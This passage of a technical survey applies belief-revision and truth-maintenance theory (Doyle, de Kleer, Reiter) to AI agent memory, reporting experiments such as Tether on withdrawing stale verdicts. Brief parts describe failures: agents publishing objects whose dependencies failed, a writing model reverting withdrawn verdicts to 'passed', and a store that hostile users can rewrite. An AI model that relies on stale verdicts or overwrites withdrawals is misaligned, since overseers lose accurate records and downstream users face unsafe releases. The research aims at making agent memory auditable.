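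A later paper, *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* (1994), proved that the two theories are mathematically equivalent. The dispute is therefore about how a system should represent what it knows rather than what it can do. Explicit reasons are better for an overseer, who can easily read and correct "*v* rests on *p*". An ordering spreads the same information over comparisons between sentences such as "*p* or *v*", which an overseer is unlikely to look up.

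Harman's distinction is still useful because a store can contain both entries whose recorded reasons have failed and entries whose reasons were never recorded. Doyle's rule gives a clear answer for the first kind, but the system cannot distinguish the second kind from a premise, so it will keep those entries whatever happens to the evidence.

### Tether

Tether, the memory system with the "derived_from" field, is the main modern test of Doyle's idea. Wang and colleagues built it for agents that publish software and other products. After each session, a language model receives the transcript and about ten related records, then writes down new facts and verdicts. It may record that an object passed verification only if the verification tool reported that it did. The model also links each verdict to the exact versions of the other objects that the verdict depends on.

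Each time the agent needs a verdict, a program follows the links without calling the model. The program withdraws the verdict if anything the verdict depends on has failed or has a newer version anywhere in the records. The agent never sees the links. It sees a withdrawn verdict as "not established", which corresponds to OUT in Doyle's system. This status means that the agent has no verdict to rely on, not that the object fails, so the agent can run the check again.

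Tether is simpler than Doyle's system. Its links are in-lists without out-lists, and each verdict has only one list, with every item on it required. Tether therefore couldn't represent the belief about the tank's pressure, which is kept as long as either the gauge or the log supports it.

To test Tether, Wang and colleagues built FALLOUT, a generator of simulated histories. The main dataset has 60 worlds set in software, research and manufacturing, with 1,632 sessions and 720 requests to publish a total of 2,903 objects. In each world, objects depend on one another, and some fail at least five sessions after the agent verified the objects that depend on them. A failure notice names only the object that failed. A language model plays the user without being told the experiment's purpose. An agent without memory records each history once, and every memory system then works from the same recording.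 When the agent checks an object, the tool reports whether it passes but not why. Each check counts as one unit of work, and the agent is instructed to reuse what its memory already establishes.

The comparison that isolates the effect of the links is between Tether and an otherwise identical memory without them.

| Memory | Unsafe publications when something upstream has failed | Checks per object |
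|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, no links | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Withdraw every verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

With the plain memory, the agent published 844 of the 1,364 objects that had an upstream failure, and with Tether it published 4. The share published with the plain memory rose from 55% when a direct dependency had failed to 71% when the failure was three or more steps away. When the agent relied on an outdated verdict and its context held no record of the failure, it published 645 of 657 objects. Even with such a record in context, it published 199 of 318, so the links were not only compensating for poor retrieval. Giving the model the whole store, both when it wrote records and when it acted on them, still left 25% unsafe.

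Tether's 37% saving in checks came mostly from objects unaffected by any failure, which the agent checked an average of only 0.15 times each. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure, which Wang and colleagues call a global flush, was just as safe but took 32% more checks because the agent had to recheck nearly every unaffected object. The test probably understates the flush's extra checks, since failures came late and close together. In a working system, failures would keep occurring, and an agent using the flush would end up checking almost everything.

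The published memory systems Graphiti and A-Mem don't record the reasons for beliefs. Graphiti drops an old fact when a new one contradicts it, much as a coherence theory would. But "the key has been revoked" doesn't contradict "the library passed verification" unless the system also holds that the library depends on the key. With A-Mem, the agent's context included the name of the failed object for over 99% of the affected objects. With both systems, the agent was fairly safe mainly because it checked most objects anyway. In a smaller test, when the agent was told to rely on its memory, it published 37% of the affected objects with A-Mem and 26% with Graphiti.

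The results also help assess the objection that recording reasons uses too many resources. The links took up 11% of Tether's store, and following them took 0.07 milliseconds per request. Most of the overhead came from writing the links, which raised the number of tokens the writing model used by 21%.

In a variant where the program wrote withdrawals into the store as "not established" after each session instead of recomputing them, unsafe publications rose from 0.3% to 2.0%. In later sessions, the writing model changed 53 of these values back to "passed". Doyle's design avoids this kind of error because the problem solver supplies reasons and only the program sets the labels.

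Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still correct, always because a newer version of some dependency had appeared. These withdrawals caused no unsafe publications, but the agent had to check the objects again each time it needed them.

### When a dependency is missing

In the main test, the user stated each dependency in the same message that asked for verification, and Tether's writing model recorded 99.8% of them. Because real records are less tidy, Wang and colleagues also ran a smaller test of 20 worlds in which the dependencies sometimes arrived in a separate session.

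| When the user stated the dependency | Links recorded | Unsafe publications when something upstream had failed |
|---|---|---|
| With the request to verify | 100% | 0.6% |
| In an earlier session | 84% | 9.4% |
| In a later session | 66% | 22.1% |

The figure for later sessions is imprecise because it comes from few worlds, but missing links clearly caused the increase. The agent published 1 of 370 affected objects when the chain of links was complete and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. When the experimenters supplied the true links, the overall rate in this test fell from 9.1% to 0.2%.

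The links went missing for two reasons. When a dependency came before the verdict, the writing model had to retrieve it while recording the verdict. The model wrote all 274 links for which retrieval succeeded and none of the 52 for which it failed. When a dependency came after the verdict, the model had to amend the stored verdict. It often recorded the dependency as a separate fact instead, even when the verdict was in its context.

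A failure can also go unrecorded. Tether's unsafe rate was 30% when a weaker open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, did both the writing and the publishing. Of the 411 unsafe publications, 210 involved a missing link and 201 rested on a failure that the model had never written down. A similar problem arose in a replay of 24 published security advisories for the Go programming language. When the user mentioned an advisory while asking for something else, the agent published two thirds of the directly affected versions, because the advisory gave only a range of version numbers and the writing model didn't work out which stored versions fell within it.

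Two other 2026 systems get good results partly because their benchmarks supply this information. *PACMI*, from an overlapping team, marks memories that depend on a changed one as needing verification or as useful only for historical questions. It answered 99% of 300 test questions correctly, against 90% for the best alternative, but the test supplied all the dependencies. When the researchers switched off the step that passes changes along the links, errors rose only from 3 to 11, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.0574). Each case had just six earlier memories, and the answering model nearly always saw the new evidence anyway, so this was a weak test of how much the links help. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) records what each claim in a conversation rests on, and proves that withdrawing a claim flags exactly the claims recorded as depending on it. In a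 test where 35–40% of the facts were later replaced, its system raised accuracy on simple questions from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%. The benchmark supplied the updates in structured form in that run, but the system still beat ordinary retrieval when GPT-4o extracted them from raw text. These questions asked for current values, so they test whether the system replaces old facts more than whether it withdraws conclusions that rested on them.

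The guarantee proved by He and colleagues covers only recorded dependents, and the same limit applies to Doyle's system. If the agent wrote *v* into the tank store without listing *p* as a reason, *v* would be a premise, and withdrawing A, B or L could not affect it. Every label would be correct under the rules, and an auditor would find nothing wrong. A store can show this gap by distinguishing entries that need no reasons, such as a reading taken directly from a certificate, from entries whose reasons nobody recorded. Even a complete list shows only the reasons the writer stated, which may differ from what led the model to its conclusion.

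Some dependencies are never stated. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a saved train recommendation that becomes useless when the destination changes, though no later message mentions the train. The TRACE system handles such cases when an agent rejoins a team after an absence. A language model looks for recent events that might undermine a stored item, and a second step judges each pair. On a benchmark of such implicit changes, an agent running a Qwen model scored 52% with TRACE and 30% with MemTX, which repairs records along declared links, but TRACE used about 2.3 times as many tokens. On a smaller set of the same cases, CUPMem, which reworks the memory whenever new information arrives, scored 81% to TRACE's 59% but used four times as many tokens as TRACE. Inferring dependencies is therefore possible, but it uses many tokens and still misses many of them.

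A less demanding safeguard is to stop relying on the links when they may be incomplete. In the test with separated dependencies, the global flush led to no unsafe publications among 451 affected objects. It used 0.85 checks per object, compared with Tether's 0.60. Wang and colleagues advise verifying everything when even one unsafe publication would be unacceptable.

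## Assumption-based truth maintenance

Johan de Kleer found Doyle's single labelling too limiting while he was writing programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program predicts the circuit's behaviour by assuming that each component works. When predictions conflict, it has to compare them to locate the fault. *An Assumption-Based TMS* describes de Kleer's system, usually called an ATMS, which keeps the conflicting conclusions side by side. For each conclusion, it records which sets of assumptions would be enough to derive it, without deciding which assumptions are true.

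### Labels

An assumption is a claim that the system can adopt or drop, and an environment is a set of assumptions. In the tank example, the assumptions are the four outside claims A, B, L and I. The rules r1 to r4 are premises, so they hold whatever the system assumes. As in Doyle's system, the problem solver supplies the reasons, but the reasons here have no out-lists.

The label of a node is a list of environments from which it follows.

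| Node | Label |
|---|---|
| *p* (the pressure is 40) | {A, B}, {L} |
| *v* (the valve may be opened) | {A, B}, {L} |
| not-*p* | {I} |
| Contradiction | {A, B, I}, {L, I} |

The first row means that *p* follows if A and B are both true, or if L is true. The environments in the last row are the nogoods, which the program keeps in a separate list. The program can keep both *p* and not-*p*, each with its own label. A contradiction affects only conclusions that need every assumption in some nogood.

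João Martins and Stuart Shapiro developed the same idea in parallel at the State University of New York at Buffalo, in a knowledge representation system called SNePS. De Kleer writes that Martins's system isolates contradictions in a similar way to his own.

A correct label has four properties:

| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | The node follows from every environment listed | *p* has {B}, although a reading from an uncalibrated gauge is not enough |
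| Completeness | Every consistent environment from which the node follows contains a listed one | *p* has only {A, B}, so it would seem to depend on the gauge |
| Minimality | No listed environment contains another | *p* has {L} and {A, L}, although A adds nothing to L |
| Consistency | No listed environment contains a nogood | A conclusion that needs both *p* and I has {L, I} |

If a label has all four properties, the program can determine whether *p* follows from a given consistent set of assumptions by checking whether the set contains {A, B} or {L}, without repeating any reasoning. De Kleer stores each set as a string of bits, which makes the check very fast.

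### How a new reason changes the labels

When the problem solver adds a reason, the program updates the labels as follows:

1. It takes one environment from the label of each node on the in-list and merges them into one set. It does this for every possible combination, and adds the results to the conclusion's existing label.
2. It deletes any set that contains a known nogood or another set on the list.
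3. If the label has not changed, it stops.
4. If the conclusion is the contradiction node, the new sets are nogoods. The program deletes every environment that contains one of them from every other label in the store.
5. Otherwise, it goes back to step 1 for each reason that has the conclusion on its in-list.

The process always ends, because a finite number of assumptions has a finite number of subsets. In the tank example, it runs like this:

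| Reason added | Sets formed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B give *p* | {A} ∪ {B} | *p* has {A, B} |
| *p* gives *v* | {A, B} | *v* has {A, B} |
| L gives *p* | {L} | *p* has {A, B} and {L}, and step 5 passes {L} on to *v* |
| I gives not-*p* | {I} | not-*p* has {I} |
| *p* and not-*p* give a contradiction | {A, B} ∪ {I} and {L} ∪ {I} | The nogoods are {A, B, I} and {L, I} |

Step 2 has nothing to delete here, but it does in one of de Kleer's examples. The assumptions are numbered 1 to 5, and {1, 2, 5} is a nogood. The equation *x* + *y* = 1 has the label {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4}, and *x* = 1 has the label {1, 3}, {4, 5}. Together they give *y* = 0, and merging their environments produces {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4, 5}, {1, 2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 4, 5}. The second set is deleted because it contains the nogood, and the third because it contains the first, so the label of *y* = 0 is {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4,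 5}.

The final labels do not depend on the order in which reasons arrive, so two copies of the store with the same assumptions and reasons always have the same labels. Two copies of Doyle's system, by contrast, can reach different conclusions about which pump is on duty. Circular reasons need no special treatment. If somebody adds a reason from *v* back to *p*, the program passes the environments of *v* to *p*, which already has them, and stops at step 3.

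Removing a reason is much harder than adding one. If the reason helped to produce a nogood, the program may have to withdraw that nogood, restore longer nogoods that it had made redundant, and recheck every label in the store. De Kleer's program can do this, but he advises against it and recommends attaching an extra assumption to any reason that might turn out to be wrong. If r1 had such an assumption, R, then *p* would have the label {A, B, R}, {L}, and the conflict with the inspector could be evidence against the rule as well as the gauge. To retract r1, the problem solver would declare {R} a nogood. To suspend a source temporarily, an overseer can simply ignore environments that contain it. Declaring a nogood would be a poor choice here, because undoing it requires the same repair as removing a reason.

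### Nogoods and the choice of what to give up

The four assumptions have 16 subsets. Five contain a nogood, which leaves 11 consistent ones. The maximal consistent subsets, to which no other assumption can be added without a contradiction, are {A, B, L}, {A, I} and {B, I}.

If the base consists of the four claims and the rules are protected, the maximal consistent environments are what the theory of belief bases calls the remainders that avoid a contradiction, and the nogoods are the kernels of a contradiction. The label of *p* lists the kernels for *p*, with the protected rules left out. The match is not perfect, because {L, I} implies every sentence in classical logic and so can be a kernel for a claim about an unrelated pump, while an ATMS leaves such sets out of its labels.

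A set of assumptions is consistent exactly when it contains no nogood, so the system has to drop at least one assumption from each nogood. A hitting set is a set that shares at least one member with every nogood, and it is minimal if removing any member would stop it from being a hitting set. The tank example has three minimal hitting sets. Dropping {I} leaves {A, B, L}, dropping {A, L} leaves {B, I}, and dropping {B, L} leaves {A, I}.

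In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) used the same structure to explain faults in devices. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components such that the observations are consistent with all the other components working. A conflict set is a set of components that cannot all be working. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still uses this as the standard characterization.

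His main example is a circuit that adds three binary digits using five logic gates. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output a sum digit of 0 and a carry digit of 1, but it outputs 1 and 0. The wrong sum shows that gates X1 and X2 cannot both be working, and the wrong carry shows that X1, A2 and O1 cannot all be working. There are three diagnoses: {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. The tank conflict has the same form. The inspector's report corresponds to X1, the log to X2, and the calibration and the reading to A2 and O1.

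A minimal diagnosis need not have the fewest faults. {X2, A2} counts as a diagnosis even though {X1} has only one member, and the theory does not imply that the inspector is the most likely to be wrong just because dropping one report would resolve the conflict. Reiter proved that if all the components outside a diagnosis are working, every component in it must be faulty. An overseer who trusts the calibration and the inspector therefore has to reject both the gauge reading and the log.

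Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's published algorithm can miss some diagnoses, and they gave a corrected version with a proof. In a belief store, such an error would hide a possible explanation from the overseer. Missing inferences are a more likely problem. Reiter's algorithm assumes a theorem prover that finds every contradiction, whereas an ATMS works only with the reasons it receives. If the problem solver is a language model that fails to detect a conflict, the store will have no nogood for it.

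### What an overseer can ask

An overseer can use labels to find out what the system would conclude without a given source, because the program can ignore every environment that contains that source. Leaving the inspector's report aside, if the program ignores L, *p* still has the environment {A, B}, and if it ignores A or B, *p* still has {L}. With Doyle's system, the overseer would have to withdraw each source in turn, relabel the store, read the result and put the source back.

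The same label shows how many claims must fail before a conclusion loses its support. For *p*, whose label contains {A, B} and {L}, at least two must fail: L and either A or B. This is reassuring only if the sources are independent. If the operator copied the log entry from the gauge, a single broken gauge would make both B and L misleading, and the label would not show this unless somebody had recorded where the log entry came from.

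A conclusion holds whichever source is wrong if it follows from each of the three maximal consistent environments. *p* and *v* follow only from {A, B, L}, and not-*p* follows only from the other two, so none of them qualifies. But suppose the store also contains "the tank has a gauge", which follows from the calibration claim alone and from the reading alone. Its label is {A}, {B}, and each environment contains A or B, so it holds in all three. A system that kept only the claims common to all three environments would keep none of the four, and would lose this conclusion too.

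"Whichever source is wrong" here covers only the minimal explanations of the conflict. If the certificate and the telemetry both belonged to another installation, A and B would both be false, and the conclusion about the gauge would lose its support. An overseer can test this case by excluding both A and B.

To decide whether to open the valve or leave it shut, an agent must choose an environment to act on. Two agents with identical labels can choose different environments, so an auditor needs a record of that choice as well as the labels.

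### How large labels become

With *n* assumptions there are 2ⁿ environments, and a label can grow exponentially. Suppose a plant has 30 tanks, and two independent sources report a normal pressure for each. The problem solver needs 61 reasons to conclude that all the pressures are normal: two for each tank and one that combines them. But an environment for that conclusion can use either source for each tank, so the conclusion's label has 2³⁰ environments, more than a billion. Doyle's system would store the same 61 reasons but only one IN or OUT mark per node.

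De Kleer nevertheless considers his system practical with as many as 1,000 assumptions. The program stores only the smallest environments, and a short nogood rules out every larger set that contains it. He argues that it is difficult to construct a problem that forces the program to consider all 2ⁿ environments, unless the problem has 2ⁿ solutions or takes comparable work to set up. The plant does not need all 2ⁿ environments, however, and is already infeasible with 60 assumptions.

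The plant has difficulty because its sources agree. De Kleer designed the system for searches in which most combinations of assumptions fail, so nogoods rule out much of the search. A belief store with several reliable sources for each claim has few nogoods, and each additional source can lengthen the labels of the conclusions that depend on it. The extra sources protect the store from a single false entry, but they also make complete labels harder to compute.

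De Kleer's program also saves work by checking each environment for contradictions only once, treating nogoods of one or two assumptions separately because they are common, and discarding assumptions that can no longer matter, typically about 30% of them. He suggests, without having tried it, computing a label only when somebody asks for it. A program can answer a single what-if question without labels by starting from the chosen assumptions and following the recorded reasons forward, which is quick even for the plant. Full labels are worth computing when an overseer asks many such questions, or wants to know every combination of sources that would be enough to support a conclusion.

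### Defaults

The basic system can't express "*v*, unless an alarm is recorded", because its reasons have no out-lists. A designer can instead add an assumption N, "there is no alarm", and require it for *v*. The label of *v* then becomes {A, B, N}, {L, N}. If an alarm report M arrives as another assumption, the designer makes {M, N} a nogood.

This records the conflict but, unlike an out-list, does not make the alarm defeat the default. M and N have equal status, so {A, B, L, N} is still a maximal consistent environment, and an agent that chose it would ignore the alarm and open the valve. The designer has to add a rule, outside the labels, that gives a recorded alarm priority over the assumption that there is none. Entering the alarm as a premise would remove N from every label, but if the alarm turned out to be a test, withdrawing the premise would require the computationally intensive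 repair. In a companion paper, de Kleer extended the system to handle several kinds of default reasoning.

### An agent's research ledger

*AutoResearch* (Kumar, Lagun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to using ATMS labels. Its agents search the literature, run experiments and draft papers, and a ledger tracks which claims in a draft still have support. For each claim, the ledger stores one or more sets of evidence, each sufficient to support the claim by itself. These sets correspond to the environments in an ATMS label. A claim that loses one set can therefore still be supported by another, unlike a verdict in Wang and colleagues' Tether.

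The ledger matches only part of de Kleer's system. It has no nogoods, and contradicting evidence only makes a claim "contested". It also considers a single current body of evidence instead of comparing alternatives. An overseer could therefore find out what support a claim would lose if a given source were removed, but not which claims would hold no matter which source is wrong.

Within the shared part, Kumar and colleagues compared the ledger with small implementations of Doyle's and de Kleer's systems on 3,600 simulated withdrawals of evidence. Both classical systems agreed with an independent reference program every time, and the ledger agreed 3,551 times. In 25 of the other 49 cases, the ledger had already blocked a statement and so did not report it as newly affected. In the remaining 24, it withdrew too much because it could not store two different relations between the same piece of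 evidence and the same claim.

Errors in recording the evidence did far more damage. In another simulation, Kumar and colleagues corrupted the recorded links, withdrew evidence, and counted the statements that the ledger still allowed into the paper after they had lost their support. With correct links, the ledger allowed none. The middle column of the table below shows how each kind of error could affect the label of *p* in the tank example, where S is the pump's service record.

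| Recording error | Possible label of *p* | Unsupported statements still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of links missing | {A}, {L} | 17.2% |
| 10% extra, false links | {A, B}, {L}, {S} | 23.4% |
| Every joint requirement split into separate reasons | {A}, {B}, {L} | 57.1% |

Each of these labels is correct given the recorded reasons but unsound given the real ones. With the second label, the system would keep *p* even if the certificate, the telemetry and the log all proved false, because the pump's service record would still appear to support it. Missing links do disproportionate harm because a claim that needs several pieces of evidence loses its protection when one of them goes unrecorded. The percentages depend on the mix of claims chosen for the simulation, and the researchers have not yet measured how often real research agents make such errors.

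## Conflicts between validated inputs

Truth maintenance can show which claims cannot all be true, but the system still has to decide which of them to give up. This is hardest when every claim has passed the store's entry checks, because none stands out as likely to be wrong.

### What validation checks

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (Alqithami, 2026) gives an example of validation. Evidence arrives as typed records, such as a tool's output or a retrieved passage. A program checks that each record has the required fields and a genuine signature, and that it passes a test for its type. For a tool's output, the test may be to run the tool again and compare the results. For a passage, the program confirms that it came from an allowed source within an allowed period.

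These checks establish where a record came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that its content is true. Alqithami notes that a signature does not make a record's label correct. In a test on 200 scientific claims, the system could change its answer only when it had validated evidence. Twenty of the changes improved the answer and twelve made it worse.

All four claims about the tank can pass such checks. The calibration certificate may be genuine even if someone dropped the gauge the next day. The telemetry may carry a valid signature while the sensor is stuck. The operator did write 40 and the inspector did sign the report, but either may have looked at the wrong tank.

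Contradictory claims can both pass validation because each check covers only one input. *ConflictScore* (2026) compares inputs and counts a claim as in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. This test would catch the disagreement between the log and the inspector about *p*. Without the log, it could miss the conflict between A, B and I, because neither the certificate nor the reading supports *p* by itself. A program can find that conflict only by combining entries and drawing inferences from them.

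Official documents can conflict too. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a system that searches police policies already in use for contradictions. The system found 16 of the 26 known conflicts in its benchmark. It missed six in a first screening step and four more when it tried to confirm what the screening had found.

### Conflicts that nobody notices

Dividing the reading among several agents can make conflicts harder to notice. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 conflicts in the document collections of 11 legal review tasks by changing a recurring figure in some documents but not in others. The agents had to write a report on any problems they found and were not told about the planted conflicts. Three models did each task twice under each of three arrangements, with roughly equal spending.

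| Arrangement | Both claims retrieved | Conflict detected |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| A lead agent may delegate to workers | 62.8% | 24.2% |
| Workers must read assigned parts, and the lead cannot open the documents | 68.7% | 13.2% |

With compulsory delegation, the workers together found both figures more often, but they reported both to the lead for only 35.2% of the pairs they found. A worker who sees only one revenue figure has no reason to suspect it. When one worker read both figures, delegation detected 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When the figures went to different workers, it detected 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for the single agent.

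Detection fell slightly overall. It fell by 5.5 percentage points for each of the two GPT models and rose by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Compulsory delegation also changed several things at once, including the lead's access to the documents, so the experiment can't show which change caused the fall.

The single agent had retrieved both figures for half of the conflicts but reported only a sixth of them. A belief store might help, because a program could compare all entries about the same company and year even if no agent had read both. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, and it would work only if the workers recorded the figures in a comparable form.

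### When the newest claim should win

AGM's success postulate settles every conflict in favour of the new claim. *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* states the underlying assumption that the existing beliefs are less reliable than the new information.

In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern ask when that assumption is reasonable. It makes sense if the system revises only by claims it has already decided to accept, but then the postulate doesn't help with the difficult decision, which is whether to accept a claim in the first place. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a heavy textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. One observation probably won't change her mind, though repeated experiments might.

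The postulate also makes sense if the system has reliable sensors, so that it knows whatever it observes. But such a system could never observe *p* and then not-*p* about the same moment. If two validated inputs contradict each other, at least one of them is not knowledge, so this defence of the postulate fails.

Friedman and Halpern mention a partial remedy, treating the sensor's reading as the reliable observation and modeling separately how it relates to the world. The tank store already does this with B, "the gauge shows 40". It could also record "the operator wrote 40" and "the inspector reported that the pressure is not 40". Those two sentences conflict only when the system infers the pressure from them, and that inference is the uncertain step.

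A newer claim deserves priority when the world may have changed, as with a later pressure reading. But when all the claims concern the same moment, Delgrande, Dubois and Lang see no reason to prefer the more recent one, in *Iterated revision as prioritized merging*. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) gives priority to recent observations, but describes this as just a convention that simplifies the exposition. In a belief store, a claim may arrive later only because the network was slow or an inspector typed up his notes late.

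If designers want an overseer's corrections to prevail every time, they have a reason to give the overseer priority regardless of when a correction was made. If corrections prevailed only because they were newer, the next telemetry message could undo them.

### Who is probably wrong about the tank

The tank conflict has three minimal resolutions: rejecting I, rejecting A and L, or rejecting B and L. Suppose the sources work properly independently of one another, with probabilities 0.95 for A, 0.98 for B, 0.90 for L and 0.99 for I. A source that fails may still be right by luck, so the log and the inspector can both fail at once. The rules are certain, and the conflict only rules out the combinations in which I and L both work, or I, A and B all work.

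If I has failed, any combination of the others is possible, so this case has a weight of 0.01. If I has worked, then L must have failed, and A and B cannot both have worked:

0.99 × 0.10 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.069 ≈ 0.0068

The probability that the inspector is wrong is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0068) ≈ 0.59

The next table divides this up by which sources failed.

| What failed | Weight | Share |
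|---|---|---|
| Only I | 0.01 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.00838 | 49.8% |
| I and at least one other | 0.01 − 0.00838 = 0.00162 | 9.6% |
| Only A and L | 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.00485 | 28.8% |
| Only B and L | 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.00188 | 11.2% |
| A, B and L | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.00010 | 0.6% |

Although the inspector is the most reliable of the four sources, the inspector is also the most likely to be wrong here, because the inspector can be right only if two independent lines of evidence are both wrong.

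Now suppose the operator simply copied the number from the gauge, so that the log is not independent evidence. L drops out of the calculation, and the case in which the inspector is right has a weight of 0.99 × 0.069 ≈ 0.068:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.068) ≈ 0.13

The entries and their reliabilities are the same as before, but the inspector is now probably right. The source field should therefore record what the operator looked at as well as who wrote the entry. A store that recorded only "operator's log" would give 59% in both cases, and in the second it would identify the wrong entry as mistaken.

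The first result is also sensitive to the estimates. If the inspector's reliability were just over 0.993 instead of 0.99, the inspector would be more likely right than wrong. Few plants know their inspectors' reliability that precisely, but they can easily ask an operator whether he copied a number. The calculation also ignores that two sources failing independently would seldom both arrive at exactly 40. Accounting for this would make the inspector less likely to be right when the log is independent.

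### Ranking the sources

The simplest alternative to recency is source priority. The system goes down a ranking of sources and keeps each claim that is consistent with those it has already kept. The tank's sources, ranked by reliability, are I, B, A, L. The system keeps I and B, then rejects A and L.

A strict ranking never lets several weaker sources outweigh a stronger one, so it favors the inspector over the gauge and the operator's log. If the log is independent of the gauge, this is the wrong choice, since the inspector is probably mistaken. If the operator copied the gauge, the ranking gives the most probable answer, that the gauge is out of calibration. Source priority therefore works best when the lower-ranked sources add little independent evidence.

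A ranking can be based on each source's track record. Konieczny, Perrotin and Pino Pérez assume an oracle, a source that never errs, and estimate the reliability of the other sources by comparing their claims with it. They then reorder the messages so that those from more reliable sources come last and take precedence under ordinary repeated revision. Messages from the same source stay in their original order, so its later statements can still correct its earlier ones. A plant has no oracle, and later inspections could replace it only for claims that somebody checked. Even then, a source's good record on pressure readings is weak evidence that it is reliable about valve seals.

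### Rules that can refuse a new claim

*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) uses "non-prioritized" for belief change in which new information gets no special priority for being new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes semi-revision, selective revision and David Makinson's screened revision. *Credibility Limited Revision* (Hansson, Fermé and colleagues, 2001) defines credibility-limited revision, and *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) adds an intermediate level. In the table, *S* is a belief base, *K* is a belief set, and \* and ÷ are ordinary revision and contraction.

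| Method | Result of receiving *x* | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-revision | (*S* ∪ {*x*})! | Add *x*, then restore consistency (the "!") by giving up *x* or something older |
| Screened revision | *K* \* *x* if *x* is consistent with the core beliefs, otherwise *K* | Refuse anything that contradicts the core, and never remove a core belief |
| Credibility-limited revision | *K* \* *x* if *x* is in the set of credible sentences, otherwise *K* | Accept credible claims and ignore the rest |
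| Two-level version | *K* \* *x* at the upper level, *K* ÷ ¬*x* at the lower level, otherwise *K* | For moderately credible claims, stop believing the opposite without accepting *x* |
| Selective revision | *K* \* *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) follows from *x* | Accept only part of what the input says |

Semi-revision offers the same three ways out of the tank conflict, and the inspector's report gets no advantage from arriving last. The danger is that the system may reject a report and then forget it. Suppose a second inspector, just as reliable and independent of the first, also finds that the pressure is not 40. The probability that both inspectors are wrong is

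0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0069) ≈ 0.014

A system that had discarded the first report would calculate a 59% probability that the second inspector is wrong, and would reject that report too. It could keep rejecting inspectors one at a time indefinitely. The other methods have the same problem whenever they leave the beliefs unchanged. The store should therefore keep rejected claims, marked as rejected, and count them when new evidence arrives.

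The result of screened revision depends on which beliefs the designers put in the core. If the core contains A, B and r1, the system will reject every report that the pressure is not 40, so no inspector's report can reveal a broken gauge.

Credibility-limited revision needs a standard of credibility, and the obvious one is whether an input has passed validation. Hansson and colleagues point out that two sentences can each be credible without being credible together, as with a claim and its negation. If validation is enough for credibility, the system accepts each of two conflicting validated inputs as it arrives, and the later one overrides the earlier. The success postulate then holds for every validated input. The method helps with such conflicts only if credibility depends on something more, such as how well the rest of the store supports a claim.

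The two-level version suits the tank better. If the inspector's report is at the lower level, the system stops believing *p* without starting to believe not-*p*, so it has no grounds for opening the valve. The drawback is that a source too weak to be believed can still make the system drop a belief. A faulty sensor that kept sending moderately credible reports could leave the system with no view about the pressure.

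Selective revision is useful for compound reports. If the inspector writes that the pressure is not 40 and that the valve's seal is worn, the system can accept the claim about the seal and reject the one about the pressure. This goes wrong when both claims share a cause of error. For example, an inspector who was looking at the wrong tank is likely to be wrong about the seal too. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) extends selective revision to changes in the world, for cases where only part of a reported change could have happened.

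Choice contraction requires the system to give up at least one sentence from a given set, whereas package contraction requires it to give up all of them. Suppose the store contains all four claims and the set is {*p*, not-*p*}. Choice contraction, if it removes as little as possible, leads to the same three ways to resolve the conflict. Package contraction removes I, L and either A or B, which leaves the system with no view about the pressure. The weakness of choice contraction is that giving up any sentence in the set satisfies its success condition, so an agent with orders to open the valve could always satisfy it by dropping the claim that stands in its way.

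### An acceptance rule in practice

*Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) tests a rule of this kind with a belief store built around a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. When a user contradicts a stored belief, the program accepts the correction if its confidence in the belief is below 0.75 or if a separate collection of documents supports the correction. Otherwise it keeps the belief and logs the refusal. If the store has no entry on the matter, the program accepts whatever the user says.

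The test consisted of 120 simulated conversations based on 60 geographical facts, with a mixture of true and false corrections.

| What the user corrected | True corrections accepted | False corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A belief in the store | 12 of 27 (44%) | 19 of 131 (15%) |
| Something not in the store | 93 of 93 | 62 of 62 |
| Total | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 81 of 193 (42%) |

The totals overstate how well the rule accepts true corrections, because most of those it accepted concerned matters on which it makes no judgement. For beliefs in the store, it distinguished true corrections from false ones but rejected more than half of the true ones. The difference in how it treated true and false corrections came from the documents, which covered 34 of the 60 subjects and included one outdated entry. Cochinescu notes that the size of this difference depends on how complete and current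 the documents are.

Cochinescu also admits that a hostile user can rewrite any belief held with confidence below 0.75, because the program accepts corrections to such beliefs even when the documents contradict the corrections. The program then stores each accepted correction with a confidence of 0.85, which is above the threshold, so a later true correction will fail unless the documents support it. Rejecting every correction that the documents contradict would close this gap, but an outdated document could then block a true correction. Cochinescu leaves such disputes to future work.

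### Merging the sources

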